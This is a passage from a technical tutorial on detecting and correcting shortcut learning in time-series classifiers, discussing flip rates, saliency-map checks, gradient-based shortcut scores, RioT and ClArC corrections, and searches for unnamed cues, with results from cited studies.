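Another option is to change the highlighted part and see how the prediction changes. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) combines saliency maps with this what-if analysis in an interactive tool, partly to inspect possible errors in the data. If replacing a one-second sensor dropout makes the model predict the labelled class, the label was probably right and the recording was damaged.

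None of this shows whether the model or the annotator is right. Any decision to change a label should be based on a video, a second sensor, a diary or at least a fresh look by someone who can read the signal. Even then, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out, relabelling can miss errors or introduce new ones.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the series that the method didn't flag. Suppose a method flags 500 of 10,000 series, and 450 of them turn out to have wrong labels. If a random sample of 200 unflagged series contains 4 errors, the 9,500 unflagged series probably contain about 190 errors in total. The method would then have found roughly 70% of all the errors. Without the sample, the reviewers would know only that 90% of the flags were right.

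## Testing a suspected shortcut and correcting the model

An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can test it without a saliency map. Suppose most recordings of faulty machines came from one sensor that adds a small spike at the start of every file. To find out whether the model relies on the spike, the auditor can add it to recordings that the model classifies as healthy and check whether the model now classifies them as faulty.

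### The flip rate

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for this test. They call it the spurious score, but "flip rate" describes it better. Suppose a cue $c$ goes with class $j$ in the training data. For a series $x$ that doesn't contain the cue, let $f(x)$ be the class the model predicts and $x \oplus c$ the same series with the cue added. The flip rate is

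$$\frac{\text{number of series with } f(x) \neq j \text{ and } f(x \oplus c) = j}{\text{number of series with } f(x) \neq j}$$

This is the share of series outside the cue's class that the model reassigns to that class once they contain the cue. The formula uses the model's predictions, not the true labels, so the test also works on unlabelled recordings.

Suppose the model calls 120 recordings without the spike "healthy", and the auditor also has 50 recordings with a natural spike that the model calls "faulty":

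| Change to the recordings | Recordings | Predictions that switch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the spike to "healthy" ones | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| Add a noise burst of similar size to "healthy" ones | 120 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Remove the spike from "faulty" ones | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |

The flip rate is 0.90. The second row is a control, because some models react to any disturbance. Schlegel and Keim found that their network for the engine recordings in FordB had learned to recognise one class and put everything else in the other. They call this a shortcut, which is debatable, since recognising one of two classes by a genuine pattern is a good strategy. But if "faulty" is the class for everything else, almost any damage to a healthy recording could flip the prediction. The same spike at another position would be a poor control, because many convolutional networks detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

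The third row shows that the spike is often sufficient for a "faulty" prediction but not always necessary. In 30 of the 50 recordings, other evidence was enough for the model to predict "faulty".

Adebayo and colleagues, who worked with X-rays and photographs of dogs, say a model relies on a shortcut if its flip rate is above 0.85 for one of their cues, and call it normal if the rate is below 0.1 for all of them. These cut-offs give clear-cut cases for experiments, but they aren't safety limits. A model with a flip rate of 0.08 could still cause trouble where the cue is common. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain. If none of 10 series flips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.26.

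A cue that raises the probability of "faulty" from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't flip the prediction, so it makes sense to record the average change in probability as well as the flips. The added cue should be no stronger than the real one, or the test will exaggerate the problem.

Overall accuracy can hide a shortcut that the flip rate exposes. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise 23 heart conditions from electrocardiograms. In half of the training recordings with an enlarged left ventricle, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value. When they added this artefact to all the test recordings, accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. But the share of patients without an enlarged left ventricle whom the network diagnosed with one rose from 0.00 to 0.43. This share is practically the flip rate, because the network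 made almost no such mistakes on clean recordings. The small drop in accuracy is to be expected, because accuracy is averaged over all 23 conditions and a large error in one lowers the average by only about 0.02.

The same cue can produce different flip rates in different models. When Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some images of diseased bowels, it led to false-positive rates of 0.39, 0.48 and 0.70 in three kinds of network. Finding a cue in the training data therefore doesn't show how much a model relies on it, and each retrained model needs a new test.

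### Whether the map marks the cue

After measuring the flip rate, the auditor can check whether a saliency map marks the cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. In the example, the auditor would compute the map for "faulty" on recordings with the spike.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, tried this with speech. They added a cough at a random point to every recording labelled "happy" and trained a network to recognise four emotions. The network's AUROC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings. They computed the maps much as LIME does, silencing random 100-millisecond segments in about 3,000 versions of a recording, but fitted a random forest instead of a linear model.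 They scored each segment by how much it helped the forest's predictions.

These maps located the coughs well, ranking a segment with a cough above one without 92% of the time on average. But in the example Bolaños and colleagues show, the network trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to an added cough, although for that network coughs had nothing to do with happiness. They suspect that it had seen very few coughs and that the unfamiliar sound disturbed its scores. They report the 92% only for the network trained with coughs, so it's unclear how much of that figure the shortcut explains. The forest's importances also have no sign, so they don't show whether a cough counted for or against "happy".

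Such maps are easier to interpret when compared with those of a control model. An auditor who controls the training can add the cue equally often to every class, train the control model on that data, and compute the same maps. A highlighted spike is evidence of a shortcut only if the highlight is clearly stronger than in the control model, because Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods can highlight a cue even in a model with a low flip rate.

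If the flip rate and the map disagree, the flip rate is better evidence of whether the model responds to the cue. If the flip rate is high but the map doesn't mark the cue, the map has missed something important, and the auditor should distrust the saliency method on this model. If the map marks the cue but the flip rate is low, the mark may be a false alarm, though the model could also be using the cue as a suppressor, to cancel noise elsewhere.

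If the auditor can add the cue, the flip rate shows whether the model relies on it, even without a saliency map. The comparison mainly tests the map, which is useful because a method that misses a cue with a flip rate of 0.90 is unlikely to find one that nobody suspects. When a cue is hard to add, such as the age of a sensor or the speed of a machine, the auditor can compare real recordings instead, for example by checking how often the model classifies healthy machines as faulty at each speed.

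### A spike at the first time step

A spike in a single reading can mislead a network. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, took 40 small public datasets with two classes each and added a spike to the first reading of every training series in one class. They left the other class and the test data unchanged, and trained a ResNet, a common convolutional network, with and without the spikes.

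At least 24 of the 40 datasets were clearly affected, judging by the networks' test loss. On GunPoint, a set of recordings of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. The test series contained no spikes, so a network that only looked for a spike would put all of them in the other class and be right about half the time. This experiment measures how much worse the network does when the cue is missing. Ibarra and colleagues didn't add spikes to the other class, so they have no flip rate.

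They propose a score that detects such shortcuts from the training data alone. For each class $c$ with $n_c$ training series, they average the gradient of the loss $L$ at each time step $t$ and take the absolute value:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{it}}\right| \qquad \mathrm{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

The SAG score is the largest share of the total gradient that falls on any one time step. In a series of 100 steps, it is 0.01 if the gradient is the same everywhere. If one step's gradient is 20 times as large as each of the others, the score is 20/119, or about 0.17. Ibarra and colleagues report a shortcut if either class scores above 0.15.

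With this threshold, they found the shortcut in 19 of the 24 affected datasets and had no false alarms on the original versions of the same data. The table shows all five misses and the four cases where the class without the spike also exceeded the threshold, with GunPoint for comparison.

| Dataset | Time steps | Score, class without spike | Score, class with spike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
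| GunPoint | 150 | 0.047 | 0.218 | Correct |
| Coffee | 286 | 0.032 | 0.112 | Missed |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 288 | 0.028 | 0.025 | Missed |
| ECG200 | 96 | 0.143 | 0.103 | Missed |
| Epilepsy2 | 178 | 0.046 | 0.072 | Missed |
| MoteStrain | 84 | 0.055 | 0.136 | Missed |
| Ham | 431 | 0.186 | 0.294 | Both flagged |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.153 | 0.251 | Both flagged |
| PowerCons | 144 | 0.164 | 0.254 | Both flagged |
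| SharePriceIncrease | 60 | 0.257 | 0.199 | Both flagged |

The most worrying miss is DodgerLoopWeekend, where the spike clearly affected the test loss, but the score of the class with the spike fell from 0.067 to 0.025.

Ibarra and colleagues count the flags on the other class as errors, which seems a little harsh. With two classes, a missing spike is evidence for the class that never has one, so a network that relies on the spike should be sensitive to the first reading in both classes. The flags correctly show that the network relies too much on one time step. But the auditor can't tell from them which class contains the cue, and for SharePriceIncrease the class without it gets the higher score.

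The lack of false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. The highest score on the original data was 0.1457, just below the threshold of 0.15, and the paper reports no separate data for choosing the threshold. If the researchers picked 0.15 after seeing these scores, they were certain to get no false alarms. A threshold of 0.11 would have flagged 22 of the 24 affected datasets, with one false alarm. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms in 24 datasets would be compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

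The threshold is also not adjusted for series length. The false alarm at 0.11 would come from ItalyPowerDemand, which has only 24 time steps, so each step naturally has a larger share. In WormsTwoClass, which has 900 steps, the scores on the original data were about 0.01.

Ibarra and colleagues' evaluation left out the 16 datasets without a clear effect, which could have provided a harder test. These datasets contained the same spike, but the networks apparently didn't depend on it much, so a good detector should rarely flag a shortcut in them.

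This score would miss a longer cue. If ten of the 100 steps in the earlier example have the large gradient, the score falls from 0.17 to 20/290, or 0.07, even though the network now depends more heavily on the cue. A cue spread evenly over $k$ steps can't score above $1/k$, so one that lasts seven steps or more stays below 0.15 even if the network uses nothing else. The score would probably also miss a spike that moves from series to series, because averaging spreads its gradient over many positions. A genuine event that always happens at the same moment would also score high, so a high score doesn't show that the time step is spurious.

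### Penalising the model for using the cue

The most direct correction is to change the training data and retrain. The auditor can remove the spike from every recording or add it to recordings until it is equally common in both classes. But some cues are hard to remove without damaging the signal, and collecting new recordings may be too expensive.

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, propose a method called RioT that leaves the data alone and changes the training. Someone marks the parts of a series that the model should ignore, and training then penalises any saliency there. If $e_t(x)$ is the saliency of time step $t$ and $a_t(x)$ is 1 for marked steps and 0 for the rest, the loss over $D$ series is

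$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_t \big(e_t(x)\,a_t(x)\big)^2$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, which applies only to saliency on marked steps. A series whose three marked steps have saliencies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 adds 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 to the penalty's sum.

RioT computes saliency with a version of Integrated Gradients that ignores the sign of the distance from the baseline. For cues such as a hum, the user can mark frequencies instead of time steps, and RioT then applies the penalty to the Fourier transform of the time map. In the earlier cosine example, that transform had false peaks. Ignoring the sign moves the largest peak in that example back to the correct frequency, but smaller false peaks remain.

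Kraus and colleagues tested RioT by adding cues to four public datasets. In one version, they replaced a stretch of each training series with a sine wave whose frequency depended on the class. In the other, they added a weak wave of this kind to each entire series. The test data contained no cues. The table shows the test accuracy of a convolutional network, averaged over classes.

| Dataset | Trained without a cue | Local wave, before RioT | Local wave, after RioT | Wave throughout, before RioT | Wave throughout, after RioT |
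|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| FordA | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| FordB | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

RioT helped in every case but never fully restored this network's accuracy. It did better with a second, larger model. On Fault Detection A with the local wave, it raised that model's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.98, the same as without a cue.

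Correcting the model also reduced errors in forecasting, where the cue was a copy of the future values placed in the input, as a transmission fault might cause. One model's mean squared error on energy data fell from 1.19 to 0.52, compared with 0.26 for a model trained without the cue.

Users don't have to mark every series. With marks on only 5% of the training series, accuracy with the local wave rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on Fault Detection A and from 0.10 to 0.53 on Sleep. Replacing up to 10% of the marks with random ones did little harm.

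All these marks came from the known location of the cue. The experiments therefore show that RioT can correct a model once someone has found the problem, but not that anyone could have found it from the saliency maps.

The researchers also had clean data for choosing $\lambda$, since their validation series contained no cues. This is an advantage because, on validation data that contains the cue, a model that uses it looks more accurate than one that doesn't, so an auditor who picks the most accurate model would probably set the penalty close to zero. Anyone with clean validation data could also simply stop training when accuracy on it stops improving. On Fault Detection A with the local wave, this worked nearly as well as RioT for the convolutional network (0.91 against 0.93) but much worse for the larger model (0.67 against 0.98).

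Correcting one shortcut can push a model towards another. When Kraus and colleagues added both a local wave and a wave that ran throughout the series to the Sleep dataset, accuracy was 0.10. Penalising only the local wave raised it to 0.24, while penalising only the other wave lowered it to 0.04. Penalising both raised it to 0.48.

### A press that runs at different speeds

Kraus and colleagues also published P2S, a dataset from a factory press that forms metal parts. In this dataset, the cue arose from the process itself. A sensor records the force during each stroke, and the model has to detect defective parts. The researchers produced defects by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the metal down, which made the parts tear.

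The press ran at six speeds, from 80 to 225 strokes per minute. Speed doesn't affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the force curve by changing the friction and the impact of the tool. An expert marked four regions of the curve that vary with speed, which make up about 27% of the 4,096 time steps.

In the training data, all the normal parts came from the three slower speeds and all the defective ones from the three faster speeds. The test data reversed this, with fast normal runs and slow defective ones. Kraus and colleagues trained the same kind of convolutional network five times for each setting:

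| Training | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| RioT, two regions marked | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| RioT, all four regions marked | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Both classes at every speed | 0.95 | 0.01 |

A model that used only speed would get every test series wrong. The uncorrected network's accuracy of 0.66 therefore shows that it had also learned something about the defects.

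The network's saliency maps highlighted the two middle regions, so the researchers marked those first. After retraining, the network still relied on wrong regions, so they extended the marks to all four. This is a good use of saliency maps, because a flip rate for the first two regions would not have shown which regions the network relied on after retraining. But the improvement from 0.78 to 0.82 is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the benefit of the extra marks is uncertain.

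The researchers knew that speed was a problem and had arranged the training data to make it one, so they didn't discover the shortcut through the saliency maps. The expert could have marked the regions by comparing force curves from different speeds, without looking at a map.

The accuracy of 0.95 isn't a strict upper limit for RioT, because that network's training and test runs differed from RioT's. It was trained on normal and defective parts at 80, 150 and 200 strokes per minute and tested at the other three speeds. Still, the result suggests that balanced data is a better remedy than a penalty, if the factory can record it.

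Two things may explain why RioT didn't do better. The marked regions include the start and end of deep drawing, the step that shapes the part, so the penalty may also have suppressed real evidence of tearing. And speed may have left traces outside the four marked regions, where the penalty couldn't remove them. A slower stroke produces more readings, and the researchers interpolated every series to the same length, which could slightly change the texture of the whole curve.

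### Corrections inside the network

Pahde and colleagues compared a penalty on the input with corrections to the network's internal activations. They used the electrocardiogram network that had learned to associate a constant first second with an enlarged ventricle.

The input penalty, called Right for the Right Reasons, resembles RioT but penalises the plain gradient in the marked region. The other methods need only a list of which recordings contain the cue, without marks showing when it occurs. They use this list to compute a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the artefact. One method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty if changes in this direction affect the output. Another, P-ClArC, removes the activation in this direction whenever the network runs and needs no retraining.

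| Correction | False positives with the artefact added | Share of relevance on the first second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty on the input | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| P-ClArC | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The relevance comes from LRP maps. Accuracy on clean recordings was 0.96 in all four cases.

The gradient penalty reduced the false positives, but the map showed even more relevance on the artefact than before. This may be because the penalty only makes the network insensitive to small changes in the constant value. The network can satisfy the penalty if its output levels off around that value, even if it still responds to the artefact as a whole. This should be harder with RioT because it uses Integrated Gradients, which was designed to avoid this weakness of the plain gradient. Pahde and colleagues didn't include RioT in their comparison.

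The maps are also misleading for the two corrections that worked. The recordings last ten seconds, so the first second would get 10% of the relevance if relevance were spread evenly. After P-ClArC, the first second still got 28%, although the artefact had almost stopped causing false diagnoses. Someone who judged the corrections by the maps would conclude that the gradient penalty had made the problem worse and that P-ClArC had only partly solved it.

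Saliency maps are even less reliable for checking a correction that trained the model to produce them. After RioT, low saliency in the marked regions shows only that the penalty worked as designed. The network may still be using the cue in a way that Integrated Gradients doesn't detect. An auditor should therefore measure the flip rate again after any correction, and look for new shortcuts with a method that wasn't used in the training.

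Internal corrections suit cues spread over the whole input, such as a hum or a drift, because nobody has to say where the cue is. The main risk is that they also remove something useful that the network represents in a similar way. In one of Pahde and colleagues' image networks, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean pictures of skin lesions from 0.85 to 0.42. A version that intervenes only under certain conditions, for example when the artefact seems to be present, kept accuracy at 0.84.

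## Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

The flip rate works only for a cue that the auditor can name and add to a recording. Often nobody suspects a particular cue. An engineer receives a trained fault detector that may rely on a spike, a hum or something no one has thought of, and hopes that saliency maps will reveal it. This works only if the cue is in the recordings the engineer looks at, the map marks it, and the engineer realises that it's irrelevant.

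### Normal models and shortcut models

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested this situation on images. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight background blur to the training images of one class. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur isn't. They used the flip rate to confirm which models relied on a cue and which were "normal".

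They then made three comparisons between saliency maps:

| Measure | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The shortcut model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High |
| Unknown cue | The shortcut model's and the normal model's maps of an image without the cue | Low |
| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the normal model's maps of an image with the cue | Low |

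The scores are structural similarities (SSIM). On the researchers' scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means that two maps are weakly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar, and above 0.75 highly similar. These are the results for bone age:

| Measure | Integrated Gradients, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Integrated Gradients, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
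| Unknown cue | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored within 0.05 of Integrated Gradients on every measure.

When the image contained the tag, the shortcut model's maps marked it fairly well. They didn't mark the blur, but this result is less certain than it looks because another table in the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on the blur. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

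A high false-alarm score means that an auditor would see much the same map whether or not the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also measured this more directly, by comparing the normal model's map with the ideal map that marks only the tag. For bone age, Integrated Gradients scored 0.46 on the normal model and 0.67 on the shortcut model, so its maps reflected some of the difference between the models. For dog breeds, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79. The plain gradient slightly reversed the expected order for dog breeds, with the normal model's map closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). These figures are the reason for comparing a model's map with a control model's.

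### What the unknown-cue score can show

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue score that maps of ordinary images don't reveal a shortcut. If the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's, the auditor won't notice anything wrong. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 is consistent with this interpretation, but the method often fails the sanity check, so its maps may look alike for almost any two models.

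This interpretation doesn't fit the results of the other three methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.35, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The shortcut model's maps of ordinary X-rays looked quite different from the normal model's, which is supposed to count in the method's favor.

A low score doesn't show that the maps reveal the shortcut either, because two normal models that start training from different random weights also produce different maps. If the similarity between normal models is also about 0.35, the shortcut has had no visible effect on the maps, whereas a similarity of 0.80 would mean it has changed them a great deal. The researchers could have calculated this baseline from the five models they trained for each condition, but the paper doesn't report it, so the unknown-cue score can't show whether the maps reveal the shortcut.

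The conclusion may still be right for a simpler reason. The score compares the suspect model with a normal one, but an auditor who had a normal model would probably just use that model instead. If the auditor has only the shortcut model's map of an ordinary hand, it's hard to see what would look wrong. A user study in the same paper, which doesn't depend on this score, also suggests that people miss cues they don't already know about.

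The researchers tested only images and say it is unclear whether the findings apply to time series. The experiment would be easy to repeat on sensor data with an injected spike or sine wave, and the repeat should also compare normal models with each other, which the original did not do.

### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps of ordinary images do contain information about an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They trained a classifier to tell from a map whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one, instead of measuring how similar the maps are.

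For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 of each, then tested it on maps of new images from the remaining 60 models. Its test accuracy is the divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5. This design solves the baseline problem that any two models differ, because the classifier has to find a difference that holds for models it has never seen.

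The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, and the cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table shows the accuracy for Integrated Gradients maps of images that did not contain the cue.

| Cue | dSprites, cue's class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, cue's class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
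| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even for images of classes that never had the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those saliency maps a person could have used.

Maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any model, scored 0.996 on the unknown-cue SSIM measure, and artificial maps built to reveal the shortcut scored 0.991. The measure barely separated useless maps from ideal ones, while the classifier's overall accuracy was 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the artificial maps.

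Adebayo and colleagues, however, report an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images. The two papers probably scaled the maps differently. SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and these can dominate the result if the values in the maps are small. So a scale on which 0.35 is "weak" and 0.75 is "high" may not apply across studies.

The reply shows that the maps contain the information, but not that an auditor can extract it. The classifier was trained on 70 models that all relied on the cue it was later tested on, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. To repeat this, an auditor would need to know the cue already in order to train dozens of models that rely on it. A more realistic test would train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe and test whether it can recognise models that rely on a square. The paper's main results don't include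 such a test.

### A cue that is missing from the recording

A model that relies on a cue often makes its most visible mistakes when the cue is absent. An engineer may ask for a map of a recording in which the fault detector missed a fault. But if the detector missed the fault because the recording had no spike, the map can't highlight the spike as the cue.

How much a saliency map can show about a shortcut that nobody has named depends on the method. Suppose the first reading is a spike of height 4 in half the training recordings and 0 in the other half, and the model multiplies this reading by 0.5 and adds the result to its score for "faulty".

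| Method | Score of the first reading, spike present | Score of the first reading, spike missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP with the average recording as baseline | 1 | −1 |

Methods with a zero baseline give the missing spike no score. SHAP marks the right place, because a first reading of 0 is unusually low compared with the average of 2. The plain gradient also marks it, because a spike there would change the output.

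These exceptions are fragile. If the network detects the spike with a unit that switches on only above a certain height, the gradient is zero when the spike is missing. If the spike can occur at any of 1,000 time steps, the average reading at each step is 0.002, so SHAP spreads the effect of the missing spike over the whole recording and gives each step a score of −0.001, which no one would notice.

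Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cue in the training data instead. They added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such image, GradCAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the problem.

Their method first finds the training images that most affect the prediction. Let $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the network's weights. It shows how the weights would have to change to alter the loss on that example. The influence of a training example on a test example is the cosine similarity of their gradients:

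$$S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

If $S$ is high, a training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. The method then computes a saliency map for the training image, $\partial S/\partial x_{\text{train}}$, using $S$ in place of a model output. This map shows which parts of the training image account for its influence on the test image.

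For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because if all the training images of sheep had the square, any influential sheep image would have it too. The map is stronger evidence, but the paper shows only one example. The researchers also report that the square received more importance as they added it to more of the training images.

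They also checked the maps on a collection of small photographs. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with average values, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The maps were clearly better than chance, but the confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the 1,000 pairs of training and test images included only 50 different test images and so weren't independent.

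Ranking training examples by influence without a saliency map can mislead an auditor. Adebayo and colleagues found that the most influential training images belonged to the test image's class more often in shortcut models than in normal ones. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that the shortcut model had learned the classes better. Adebayo and colleagues advise using a test image that contains the suspected cue, but the auditor must again suspect a particular cue first.

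The same approach should work on time series, since it needs only gradients and the training data. For a missed fault, it could show that the most influential "faulty" recordings are influential because of their first reading. The engineer would still have to know that a spike at the start of a file has nothing to do with faults.

### Sorting maps into groups

Looking at maps one at a time is slow, and an odd map may be a fluke. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It computes maps for many inputs from one class and groups similar ones. Each group may represent a different way the model recognises the class. According to Pahde and colleagues, this method revealed that an image classifier had recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

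Grouping the maps themselves works only if the cue is always in the same place. Suppose two recordings have the same spike, one at step 3 and the other at step 7, and each map marks only the spike. The maps don't overlap, so their cosine similarity is zero and they look unrelated, even though the model used the same cue in both recordings. The watermark was easier to find because it appeared in a similar position each time.

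A later version groups the relevance scores that LRP gives to units inside the network. If the analyst keeps only each filter's highest score over all positions, the two recordings look alike because both have a high score for the filter that detects spikes. Pahde and colleagues found that photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in the frame formed a group when compared by their internal scores, but were scattered when compared by their maps.

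Grouping also depends on how common the cue is. If 2% of the "faulty" recordings contain it, they may form a small group far from the rest. If half contain it, the recordings may split into two large groups, neither of which looks unusual. If all contain it, there is no separate group to find.

### An artefact in half the electrocardiograms

Pahde and colleagues tried this kind of search on time series as part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding a shortcut, representing it inside the network, correcting the model and testing it again. They used the network from the previous section, which had learned to associate a constant signal in the first second with an enlarged left ventricle. Half the training recordings from patients with this condition contained the artefact.

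They searched the recordings with an enlarged ventricle in three ways, using LRP scores from late in the network:

1. They grouped the recordings with SpRAy. Those with the artefact formed a coherent group, but not an outlying one. The researchers suspect that this was because half of the recordings had the artefact.
2. They grouped the network's internal units by how similarly the network used them across recordings. This produced an outlying group of units, including numbers 125 and 180, that responded to the artefact.
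3. They described the recordings by a small number of typical patterns of internal scores, called prototypes. One prototype relied heavily on units 125 and 180 and covered 50% of the recordings, which matches the share with the artefact.

So the shortcut left clear traces inside a time series network, but an analyst using the best-known detection method would have missed it if they had looked only for outliers.

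This was an easy case, however. A one-second flat line is obvious in a plot, so an auditor who plotted twenty examples of the class would probably have found it without any attribution method. The researchers also knew which recordings they had altered and which condition to examine, whereas an auditor would have to go through the groups for all 23 conditions without knowing whether any of them contained a shortcut.

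Once the auditor has found a few affected recordings, a concept activation vector $h$ for the artefact can help to find the others. If $a(x)$ stands for the network's internal activations on a recording $x$, that recording gets the score

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

A person marks which of the highest-scoring recordings contain the artefact, and the auditor then recomputes the direction. On images, this worked well if the direction came from a suitable layer. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, one network's AUROC was 0.70 with an early layer and 0.98 with a later one. The procedure also found artefacts that earlier annotators had overlooked. The paper gives no such figures for the electrocardiograms.

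On the electrocardiograms, a standard test based on these directions missed the shortcut. The test, called TCAV, measures the share of recordings with the artefact for which a small step in the artefact's direction would raise the score for the condition. A share of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the network doesn't rely on the artefact. The uncorrected network was only 0.06 away from 0.5, despite its false diagnoses. After P-ClArC, the most successful correction, the distance was 0.10, which would mean that the correction had made the network rely on the artefact slightly more.

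TCAV uses gradients, so it may have failed for the same reason as the gradient penalty, because the network's response had levelled off.

Concept directions also don't help an auditor who tests only the expected concepts. Adebayo and colleagues detected the tag shortcut in their bone-age models only when they tested for the tag. When they tested six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the ulna, they found no significant difference between normal and shortcut models, although six concepts are too few to rule out a difference.

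### Ranking regions across a dataset

An auditor sometimes suspects an attribute, such as the speed of a machine or the sex of a patient, without knowing how it shows up in the data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method for this case called OSCAR, which compares three models:

- the model under audit
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced between the classes
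- a model trained to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides each input into the same regions, ranks the regions by average saliency, and takes each region's median rank over the test set to get one ranking per model. If the audited model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute model.

Some resemblance is normal, because all three models may attend to the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore predicts the rankings of the audited model and the attribute model from that of the reference model, using linear regression. The differences between the actual and predicted ranks are the residuals $e_{\text{audited}}$ and $e_{\text{attribute}}$, and the final score is their correlation:

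$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(e_{\text{audited}},\ e_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

The regions that contribute most to this correlation show where the shortcut may be.

In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the attribute was gender. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images showed blond men or women who weren't blond. The correlation was 0.96 for one network and 0.85 for another. When the researchers increased the share of these exceptions to 40%, the correlation became negative. In chest X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex, the correlation started at 0.91 and 0.79 and fell towards zero.

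Achara and colleagues also checked whether a simple classifier could predict gender from the networks' internal activations. It did so almost perfectly for both the biased network (AUROC of 0.98) and the balanced one (0.97). Finding a cue in a network's activations is therefore not evidence that the network uses it for the task.

To test the highlighted regions, the researchers gave them less weight inside the network and gave more weight to regions important to the reference model. In the hair task, this raised one network's accuracy on the group with the worst results from 21% to 75%. When they shifted the weights to other places instead, accuracy stayed at 21%, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. On chest X-rays, the same change raised one network's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered the other's, perhaps because the cue was spread over the whole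 image.

OSCAR also shuffles the regions 10,000 times to test whether the correlation could be due to chance. Neighbouring regions of a smooth map have similar ranks, and shuffling doesn't preserve this similarity, so the p-values are probably too small.

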